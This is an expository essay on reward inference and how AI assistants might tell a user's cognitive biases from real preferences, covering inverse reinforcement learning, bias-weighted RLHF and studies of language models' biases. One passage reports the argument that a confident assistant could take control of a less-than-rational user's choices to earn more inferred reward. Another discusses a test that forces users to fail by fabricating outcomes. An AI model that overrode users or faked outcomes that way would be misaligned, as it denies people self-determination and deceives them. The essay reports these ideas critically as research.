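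Other people can also exploit a rule by changing the environment. If savers divide their money equally among the funds on offer, an employer or fund company can steer them by adding funds to the menu. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a $5 lottery ticket based on the coin-flip result. The seller flips a fair coin four times and counts only the flips that follow a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of these are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. Otherwise, the seller starts again. The ticket loses in six of the ten sequences that settle the bet, so it is worth only $4, even though the bet looks fair. Miller and Sanjurjo report that nearly all the researchers and students they asked had the wrong intuition about such averages. This makes it hard to accept Gigerenzer's description of people's sense of small samples as "astonishingly fine-tuned".

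Ecological rationality can also explain too much, because almost any behavior is adaptive in some imaginable environment. Keeping a losing stock, for instance, would make sense if prices usually recovered. To avoid this, researchers have to specify the rule and the environment first, then check whether the rule outperforms its rivals there. The work on take-the-best meets that requirement, but the argument that people are right to expect irregular birth orders doesn't, because it works only if one changes the question the participants answered.

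### Counting the cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths take a position between the two camps. Their approach, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call *Resource-rational analysis*, asks how a mind with limited time and computing power should think. It accepts that people depart from logic and probability theory, as Kahneman and Tversky found, but judges them by what was achievable with their resources. In simplified form, the best way of deciding is the one that maximizes

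expected value of the resulting choice − cost of the time and effort spent choosing

Suppose a quick rule takes 2 minutes and finds a hotel worth $90 to the user on average, while a full comparison takes 30 minutes and finds one worth $96. If the user's time is worth 50 cents a minute, the quick rule is better, because it leaves $89 after subtracting the value of the time spent, compared with $81 for the full comparison. If the user's time is worth 10 cents a minute, the full comparison is better, at $93 compared with $89.80. The same way of choosing can therefore be sensible for one person and wasteful for another who has the same taste in hotels.

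This approach can explain some biases without calling them irrational. Lieder and Griffiths favor an account of anchoring in which people start from the number they have seen and adjust it in steps. Each step takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, so it can be reasonable to stop while the estimate is still too close to the starting number. But researchers can rarely observe how much time and effort a step takes. If they choose these values after seeing the behavior, they can make almost any amount of bias look reasonable, so the theory needs independent measurements of both.

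Gigerenzer doesn't accept this compromise. In *The rationality wars*, he objects that other researchers redefined "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making with limited knowledge and computing power, as either optimization under constraints or plain irrationality. The two sides also disagree about why simple rules work. In the hotel example, the full comparison finds a better hotel, and its only drawback is the time it takes. Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that a simple rule can be more accurate than a full comparison even when information and computation are unlimited.

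These two reasons lead to different actions for an AI assistant. If users rely on a quick rule only to save time, the assistant can compare hundreds of hotels in seconds and offer them the result. Faster computing doesn't improve the 50-asset portfolio in the same way, because it doesn't supply the missing centuries of data.

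## Whether a machine can tell a mistake from a preference

An assistant rarely knows why its user follows a rule of thumb or turns down a bet. Usually it sees only the choice and must infer the reason from it. Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do or say, where "reward" is how much the person values an outcome. Computer scientists have studied the problem since about 2000, mostly under the name inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and looks for the behavior that maximizes it.

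### The standard model and a refused bet

The standard model assumes that people usually choose what is better for them, with random slips. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

chance of choosing an option = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. The assistant starts with a probability for each reward the person might have. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rewards that made the choice likely.

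Suppose a user refuses a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10. If the user weighs gains and losses equally, accepting is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10, or $2.50. If losses truly matter twice as much to the user, accepting is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20, or −$2.50. Refusing is worth $0 in both cases. With β at 0.4 per dollar, the first kind of user would refuse 27% of the time and the second kind 73% of the time. An assistant that initially considered the two equally likely would assign a 73% probability to the second after one refusal, and 95% after three.

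This conclusion depends on the assumption that people's errors are random. Another user might value gains and losses equally but mistakenly choose as if losses counted double. That user would also refuse 73% of the time, so the assistant can't tell from any number of refusals whether it is dealing with an error or a preference. Accepting on the user's behalf gains $2.50 on average if the refusal was an error and loses the equivalent of $2.50 if it wasn't. The assistant therefore needs to be more than 50% sure that it was an error. For a flip that wins $12 or loses $10, accepting gains $1 or loses the equivalent of $4, so the assistant would need to be more than 80% sure. Estimates of λ can't provide that probability, because they measure how heavily people weigh losses, not whether people are wrong to do so.

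The assistant can also be wrong about which options the user considered. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some such errors did no harm on average, but in the worst cases the robot moved toward the opposite of the true reward.

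### Different goals, same behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which covers everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some planner can produce any given behavior from any given reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Refusing the bet is therefore compatible with loving money, hating it or not caring about it.

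More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit the person's behavior.

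| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | By fixed habits that ignore rewards |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | As badly as possible |

Any explanation that fits the behavior contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of the behavior. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that description. A realistic account would have to add far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what this person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Even a realistic account has an equally simple opposite, in which the person's goals are all reversed and the person reliably acts against them.

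Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the absurd explanations, provided the programming language is a reasonable one. Their claim that a realistic account must be longer is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. They also point out that people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, and an assistant would need such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them.

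An assistant can rule out the absurd explanations by assuming that people want ordinary things, such as money and good food, and pursue them fairly well. The refused bet is a harder problem for its designer, because these assumptions fit both a person who hates losing money and a person who overweights losses by mistake.

Knowing how a person reached a decision could help a machine tell a mistake from a preference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and stays in, though Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If we could read the steps of her reasoning and knew what each one meant, we could tell which goal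 she had, but nobody knows how to interpret those steps in a human brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann also explain why a confident assistant might be dangerous. If a person is less than fully rational, an assistant that takes control of the person's choices can earn more of the reward it has inferred. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include a notion of self-determination that would count against such control.

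Economists face a similar problem when they estimate preferences from data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial formula that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it. The resulting reward fits the observed behavior perfectly but generally differs from the true one. Rewards that fit equally well can predict different behavior once circumstances change, so experiments that change the circumstances can help tell them apart. Such experiments wouldn't help with the refused bet, because both kinds of user act as if losses counted double in every bet the assistant could offer.

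### Early attempts to model and learn biases

One response is to build known biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait the extra day for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

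In Evans and colleagues' main example, a person walking to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut store and goes in. On three trips, the person eats donuts twice and reaches the cafe once, by a detour that avoids the nearest donut store. A standard model infers a preference for donuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe but sometimes gave in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) agreed, which is too few to show that most people would. The walker was also fictional, so neither answer could be checked against a true preference. The experiment tests whether a program can interpret behavior as people do, and people may share a mistaken idea of what counts as temptation.

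Nobody has a complete list of biases to build into a program, and choosing the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

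Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn from people's behavior how they plan. They tested it on simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. The network inferred each person's reward. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum true reward someone could collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

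| What the program assumed about planning | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People plan perfectly apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks where the reward was known | 89.5% |
| Learned from behavior alone, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned from behavior alone, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Learning helped only when the program was given some of the rewards in advance or started from the assumption that people are nearly rational.

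The neural network was also an imprecise planner. When the simulated people made no random slips, an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality did better than the learned planners for every bias tested. For example, it scored 96% for people who gave in to temptation without foreseeing it, compared with 91% for the better of the two learned planners. When random slips were added, the exact planner's score fell to 48% for those people and below 10% for some others. In these simulations, ignoring random slips usually did much more damage than ignoring a bias.

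### How much a wrong model matters

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so researchers have also studied how much its errors distort the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming rationality can produce worse estimates than ignoring the behavior. They also found that irrational behavior, correctly modeled, can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behavior does. The walker's detour, for example, reveals something about how tempting the donuts are. Someone immune to temptation would walk straight to the cafe, revealing only that they like the cafe.

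Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, a model of human behavior can be almost exactly right and still lead an assistant to infer a badly wrong reward. Their proof uses a contrived case in which a person's behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the assistant happens to observe. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models give a better guarantee. Roughly, the condition means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. This is plausible, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

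The researchers also collected data from 10 people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

That is good news for tasks with a known goal, but it helps little with the refused bet. A model's error is the gap between how it predicts people with a given reward will act and how they actually act. Hong and colleagues could measure this gap because they knew where the landing pad was. Measuring it for a user who refuses a bet would require knowing how much losses truly matter to that user, which is what the assistant is trying to find out.

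Some errors also matter far more than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much people care about the future, or to a wrong account of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even tiny errors in these two assumptions can cause large errors in the reward, while the standard model is robust to any error in β. These results are more pessimistic than the guarantee from Hong and colleagues, who assumed that the data identify a single reward. A small mistake about a user's patience may therefore matter a great deal, even though an assistant can be badly wrong about how careless the user is and do little harm.

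### Making the user fail

In *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues asked whether an assistant could detect a bias by intervening instead of just watching. They used a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a user repeatedly picks one of several options that succeed at different, unknown rates, such as four restaurants where each meal is either good or bad. The simulated user holds a belief about each option's success rate, draws one plausible value from each belief and picks the option with the highest draw. The assistant sees the picks but not the outcomes.

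A fixed bias distorts the user's perception of outcomes in the same way every time. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, so an option with a true success rate of μ seems to succeed at a rate of uμ + v(1 − μ).

| | Restaurant A | Restaurant B | Restaurant C | Restaurant D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good meals | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
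| Perceived share, u = 0.75 and v = 0.15 | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |
| Perceived share, u = 0.30 and v = 0.80 | 70% | 55% | 50% | 62.5% |

An unbiased user in a town where the true shares are those in the second row would have the same experiences as the biased user, form the same beliefs and make each choice with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish the two users by their choices, however many choices are recorded. In the third row, the biased user comes to think that the worst restaurant is the best, and to the assistant this looks like the good judgment of a user in a town where that restaurant really is the best. In simulations, programs that tried to identify biased users from as many as 800 choices were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

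The proof assumes that the assistant can't see outcomes, because an observer who saw them could tell the two users apart. A brokerage assistant can see prices, so the theorem doesn't cover the owner of the falling shares. It does apply to an assistant that books restaurants and never learns how the food tasted.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, isn't fixed in this way. In the model, the surer users are that an option is good, the less likely they are to notice when it fails, so they can stay with a poor option forever. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, they had fallen short of the results of always picking the best option by 17 times as much as unbiased users had.

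To test for this bias, the assistant makes the user keep choosing a favored option, makes every outcome a failure, and then lets the user choose freely. An unbiased user has learned from the failures and chooses something else, while a biased user has hardly noticed them and returns to the favored option. About 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95% of simulated users correctly. A gentler test never forces a choice and makes the option fail only when the user picks it. This test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced fewer than 10 forced failures on average.

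These results come from an extreme form of the bias. In the main test, users begin so confident that they notice only about one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that users at first noticed about one failure in nine, the forced test reached 95% accuracy in 24 rounds, but the gentler test still hadn't reached it after 600. They also had a small language model play the user, and it reported failures as successes at most 35% of the time, even when its confidence was high. No human users took part, so the study doesn't show how well either test would work on people.

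Forced failures can't expose every fixed bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), a forced failure looks the same to the biased and unbiased users, so the assistant can't use it to tell them apart. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how many an assistant would need. They also leave open whether an assistant could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

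Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. To run the test, a restaurant assistant would have to arrange 16 bad meals, and a brokerage assistant would have to invent losses. The test also assumes that biased and unbiased users start with the same confidence. Outside the simulation, a customer who returns to a restaurant after several bad meals may have had a hundred good ones there before, which would make returning reasonable.

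### Giving biased feedback less weight

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale, because they train their models partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores. For two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the standard choice model becomes

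chance of preferring answer 1 = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Developers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a paper from May 2026, instead have a language model judge how likely each human choice is to reflect a cognitive bias. They call this probability D and set

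β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002. This works almost like a switch, and a choice that the judge rates as 60% likely to be biased has practically no influence.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions. The smaller has 205 questions about eight biases: anchoring, the base rate fallacy, the conjunction fallacy (the error in the Linda problem), the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. For each question, they paired a biased answer with an unbiased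 one and generated preference labels, usually three in favor of the biased answer for every one in favor of the unbiased answer.

On the larger set, the original language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training on the simulated labels, with β fixed at 1, that fell to about 1.7%, and other fixed values did no better. With the adjustable β, it was 67.6%. On the smaller set, training with the adjustable β reached 49.2%, against 9% to 10% for ordinary training. Its 8.3-point improvement over the original model was not statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions. Training on the larger set did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness.

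The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognizes each bias. On the larger set, for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, the model gave the unbiased answer over 80 percentage points more often than after ordinary training. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labeled examples for each bias in the larger set to check whether the judge usually misidentified the biased answer, and reversed its scores if it did. Those labels, and the choice of which biases to include, supply the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say any such system needs.

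### When the list contains a contested bias

A theorem justifies the assumption for the conjunction fallacy, but the assumption is less secure for other entries. The smaller set includes the sunk cost fallacy, although McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that reacting to past spending is often rational. Horter and colleagues also mention framing effects and greater sensitivity to losses among the distortions that can affect feedback.

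Suppose the judge treats loss aversion as a bias, and 100 people compare two pieces of advice about the bet that wins $15 or loses $10. Seventy-five prefer the advice to refuse and 25 prefer the advice to accept. If the judge gives the first group a D of 0.8 and the second a D of 0.2, each of the 75 comparisons gets a β of about 0.000006 and each of the 25 gets almost 1. The reward model then learns almost entirely from the 25, and a language model trained on its scores will recommend the bet. The calculation is the same whether the 75 people overweighted losses by mistake, in which case the method has corrected them, or losses truly matter twice as much to them, in which case it has discarded their preferences.

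Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but respond that they reinterpret feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is reasonable for the Linda problem. But a long record of experiments can show how people behave without showing that they are making a mistake. Psychologists taught the hot hand fallacy for three decades before Miller and Sanjurjo found the error in the original test. A more cautious version could lower β only for choices that break a rule of logic or probability, and give full weight to choices that depend on how much someone minds a loss.

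The experiments would not have revealed a mistaken entry on the list. Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's scores, and by their measure the adjustment still did more good than harm when the judge was right only 57% of the time. But a judge that wrongly treats a preference as a bias errs in the same direction every time. In the larger set, the researchers also defined the correct answer as the option that the data set's measure rated least biased. If that measure wrongly counts a preference as a bias, a model scores higher by learning to ignore the preference.

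## What language models have learned about human biases

Horter and colleagues' method relies on a language model to classify human choices as biased or unbiased. Language models learn about biases mainly from published text, and much of that text predates the failed replications or doesn't mention them. For example, Kahneman's chapter on priming reached far more readers than his later blog comment about it.

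### Laws that nobody established

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, has 817 questions designed to catch people who hold common misconceptions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reprints them with their reference answers. One question is what law of human psychology Baumeister's ego depletion experiments established. Another is what law Bargh's study of elderly stereotypes "conclusively established", and a similar question covers Amy Cuddy's work on power poses, the claim that standing expansively makes people feel and act more powerful. The reference answer for both Baumeister and Bargh is that the work establishes no law because it does not replicate.

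Early models did badly on the benchmark as a whole. Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, answered truthfully 32.5% of the time. Li and colleagues raised this to 65.1% by shifting the model's internal activity in directions associated with true answers.

*REAL* (2025) includes answers from a later model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They described ego depletion as an established concept and credited Bargh with a law of "behavioral contagion". The model's answer still stated that Bargh had demonstrated the influence of subtle cues on behavior after the method from *Inference-Time Intervention* was applied. These appear to be the newest published answers to the questions, but the model is small and dates from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

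Even a correct answer from a newer model would be weak evidence, because the questions have been public for years and the model may have seen the reference answers during training. The reference answer about ego depletion is also too simple now that Dang and colleagues have found an effect after longer tasks. A better question would be how large the effect is after a five-minute task and after a forty-minute one.

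### Copying the bias in a paper

An assistant can also look up research while it works. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how reading research affects a model's choices, using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 100 separate sessions per condition. In one experiment, each session began with the title and abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion. The model then accepted or rejected coin flips in which it could win $6 or lose an amount that varied. In a follow-up, GPT-4o received the full papers. The table gives the average λ for the papers with the highest and lowest estimates.

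| Paper shown to the model | λ reported for people | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, full paper | Qwen, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Without an abstract in its prompt, GPT-4o had a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.09. To risk $100 on a coin flip, it would have needed a prize of about $179 after the first abstract and $104 after the second, although both papers analyze the same data set. The first paper describes loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction to losses, but GPT-4o still became more loss-averse when given its abstract.

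The prompt included an instruction to answer using "only" the information provided. A model could reasonably treat this as a request to choose as the people in the paper did, so the experiment partly measures how closely models follow instructions. The effect was also much smaller in Qwen than in GPT-4o. Qwen accepted 9% more bets after the second abstract than after the first, while GPT-4o accepted 105% more.

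Another experiment tested whether the models gave less weight to weak evidence. The prompt described an invented study of either 43 or 10,583 people, who were either loss averse or the reverse. In the loss-averse version, 60% of people rejected a bet that won $6 or lost $5. The margin of error on that figure is about 15 percentage points with 43 people, so the true share could be below half, but only about one point with 10,583. Sample size had almost no effect on the models' average λ. After the loss-averse version, GPT-4o averaged 1.22 with the small sample and 1.26 with the large one, and Qwen averaged 1.74 with both. After the opposite version, GPT-4o averaged 1.07 and Qwen 0.93 to 0.94.

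The models also inferred preferences from choices that didn't reveal any. Yechiam and Tarabeih told them that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. The 28 Tenits were worth more, which is enough to explain the choice, but the models went on to favor Tenits, and GPT-4o's explanations always attributed the same preference to people. A shopping assistant would make this mistake if it concluded that a user who bought the larger of two equally priced packets was loyal to its brand.

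Copying became less common when it reduced the expected payoff. In a version where people really did prefer one currency, 37.5% of sessions followed that preference when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, and 17% did when it halved the payoff. In a further test, GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, and copied the reported bias only where the possible loss equaled the possible gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested no newer models, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to current assistants. A developer could reduce the risk by giving an assistant several conflicting papers instead of only the first one a search returns.

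### Predicting which findings replicate

A model could compensate for unreliable research if it recognized which findings were unlikely to replicate. Researchers can test this by having the model play the participants and checking whether the effect appears. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 of the *Many Labs 2* studies, about 1,000 times each. In six studies, its answers varied too little to analyze. Its results agreed with the human replications in three of the other eight. It also showed a very large custody effect (d = 2.11), although thousands of people had shown a small effect in the opposite direction.

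Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried the same approach with four later models. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its positive results that were correct with the share of replicable findings it detected. They highlight a best score of 77%, from the small model Mistral 7B, but predicting that every finding would replicate would have scored 78%, because nine of the 14 had. The models were more useful as a filter, since in all but one of the settings tested, at least three-quarters of the findings they reproduced had also replicated with people.

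The *Many Labs 2* results were already public, so they could have been in a model's training data. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, avoided this problem in the first round of a contest by using replications that had not yet been published. According to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use language models or any other automated method to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The judges used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

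| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the fifths rated highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first round and 63% in the second. Predicting that every claim in the second round would replicate would have been right 55% of the time. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a consistent score below 0.20 as the target for a practical method. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that teams were overconfident in the final round, when the claims they rated most likely to replicate replicated much less often than forecast. That round covered a different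 subject, health behavior, and only 41 claims, so the decline may not mean much.

People have done better on similar material. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, while three automated systems were not consistently effective. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and trading programs bet in the same markets on 30 replications. The mixed markets matched or beat the programs alone in most fields, but five studies per field is weak evidence.

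A simple statistical formula may predict replication better than people or language models. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found that, across 70 studies, a simple estimate of the chance that a repeat study would get a significant result predicted the outcomes well, while human prediction markets were too optimistic. Developers should check that a language model beats such a formula before relying on the model's opinion of a study.

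### Human-like choices and calculated ones

An assistant that acts for its user makes choices that may also be biased. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 older models six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten about beliefs, such as judgments of probability. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more correct answers about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of the six preference questions, and the earlier Claude 2 on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human. They count departures from expected utility theory as irrational, but human-like preferences that depart from it aren't necessarily mistakes.

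Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often rely more on calculation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that they maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models in which wording outcomes as gains or losses changed the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models.

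In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), seven models from four companies answered 30 management problems, each with and without an irrelevant feature such as an anchor. Anchors strongly shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's (d = 1.89). On framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project), all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people, but with only five problems per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. The models may have recognized the textbook problems and overcorrected, though the experiment didn't test this. An assistant that overcorrects might be too quick to urge the owner of the falling shares to sell.

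Kraishan also found that reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without extended reasoning, and that more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. But some models did little extra reasoning. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) at every limit above zero, even when it could have used 8,192. An instruction to restate the numbers in the problem reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested for it, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

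Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *CogBias* and found that warning them about bias greatly reduced their tendency to choose whichever option came first, but lowered their accuracy on judgment problems by 4.4 percentage points. Without the warnings, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time on one set of questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that models are more susceptible to nudges than people are. An assistant that shops for its user could therefore introduce a new bias even as it removes another.

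### Predicting what people will choose

To judge whether a choice is unusual, an assistant needs an accurate idea of what people normally do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people had chosen between gambles in 9,831 problems. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions came closer to what people chose.

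People make a similar error about one another, tending to interpret other people's choices as rational. In a second task, GPT-4o was shown which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. Across 47 cases, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. If a user and an assistant agree about why a third person did something, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

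These were 2024 models, but studies of strategic games suggest that more capable models still have the problem. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments in which models usually played more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the game-theory solution than people did. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people contributed less and less to a shared pot over repeated rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

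A model that treats people as maximizing expected value would wrongly predict that the user in the earlier example will accept the coin flip. After the user refuses, it might infer that the user strongly dislikes losses or, if instructed to look for biases, call the refusal a mistake. The tests by Liu and colleagues don't show which interpretation a model would choose when advising someone.

### Reciting a result and acting on it

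A model may give the right answer about a failed replication and still base its advice on the original claim. Information inside a model doesn't always affect what it writes. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate true from false answers using the internal activity of the smallest LLaMA model. The classifier's accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's generated answers.

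Language models can also respond more to familiar wording than to meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to moral scenarios for which models' ratings had closely matched human ratings in earlier work. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him. Changing "shame" to "shave" raised the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, hardly changed (−3.90 to −3.82). An assistant could similarly misread a user whose message about keeping a losing stock resembles a textbook example of the sunk cost fallacy but includes a good reason to hold it.

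Researchers could test whether a model's advice is consistent with its account of the evidence for ego depletion. They could ask the model about the evidence in one conversation, and in another have a user who has spent ten minutes comparing hotels ask whether to book one. The model might correctly explain in the first conversation that brief tasks have almost no effect on self-control, then tell the user in the second to wait until their willpower recovers.

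## Trials of AI advisers that try to correct users

A language model's errors about human biases matter only if people act on its advice. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing the decisions of people who had an AI adviser with those of people who didn't, or with the same people's earlier decisions. A chatbot that argues for one answer usually moves people toward it, whether or not the answer is right.

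### Talking people out of a mistake

Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, asked 434 people online to make decisions in several scenarios, talk to ChatGPT once and then decide again. Some participants used ChatGPT with a standard prompt and others with a prompt meant to make them reflect. With the standard prompt, cognitive biases had significantly less influence on the second decisions in every scenario. The reflection prompt did not add to the improvement, although the researchers had expected it to. Everyone talked to ChatGPT, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of deciding twice. But few people in the two-response experiments corrected a wrong answer just by getting a second try, so ChatGPT probably helped.

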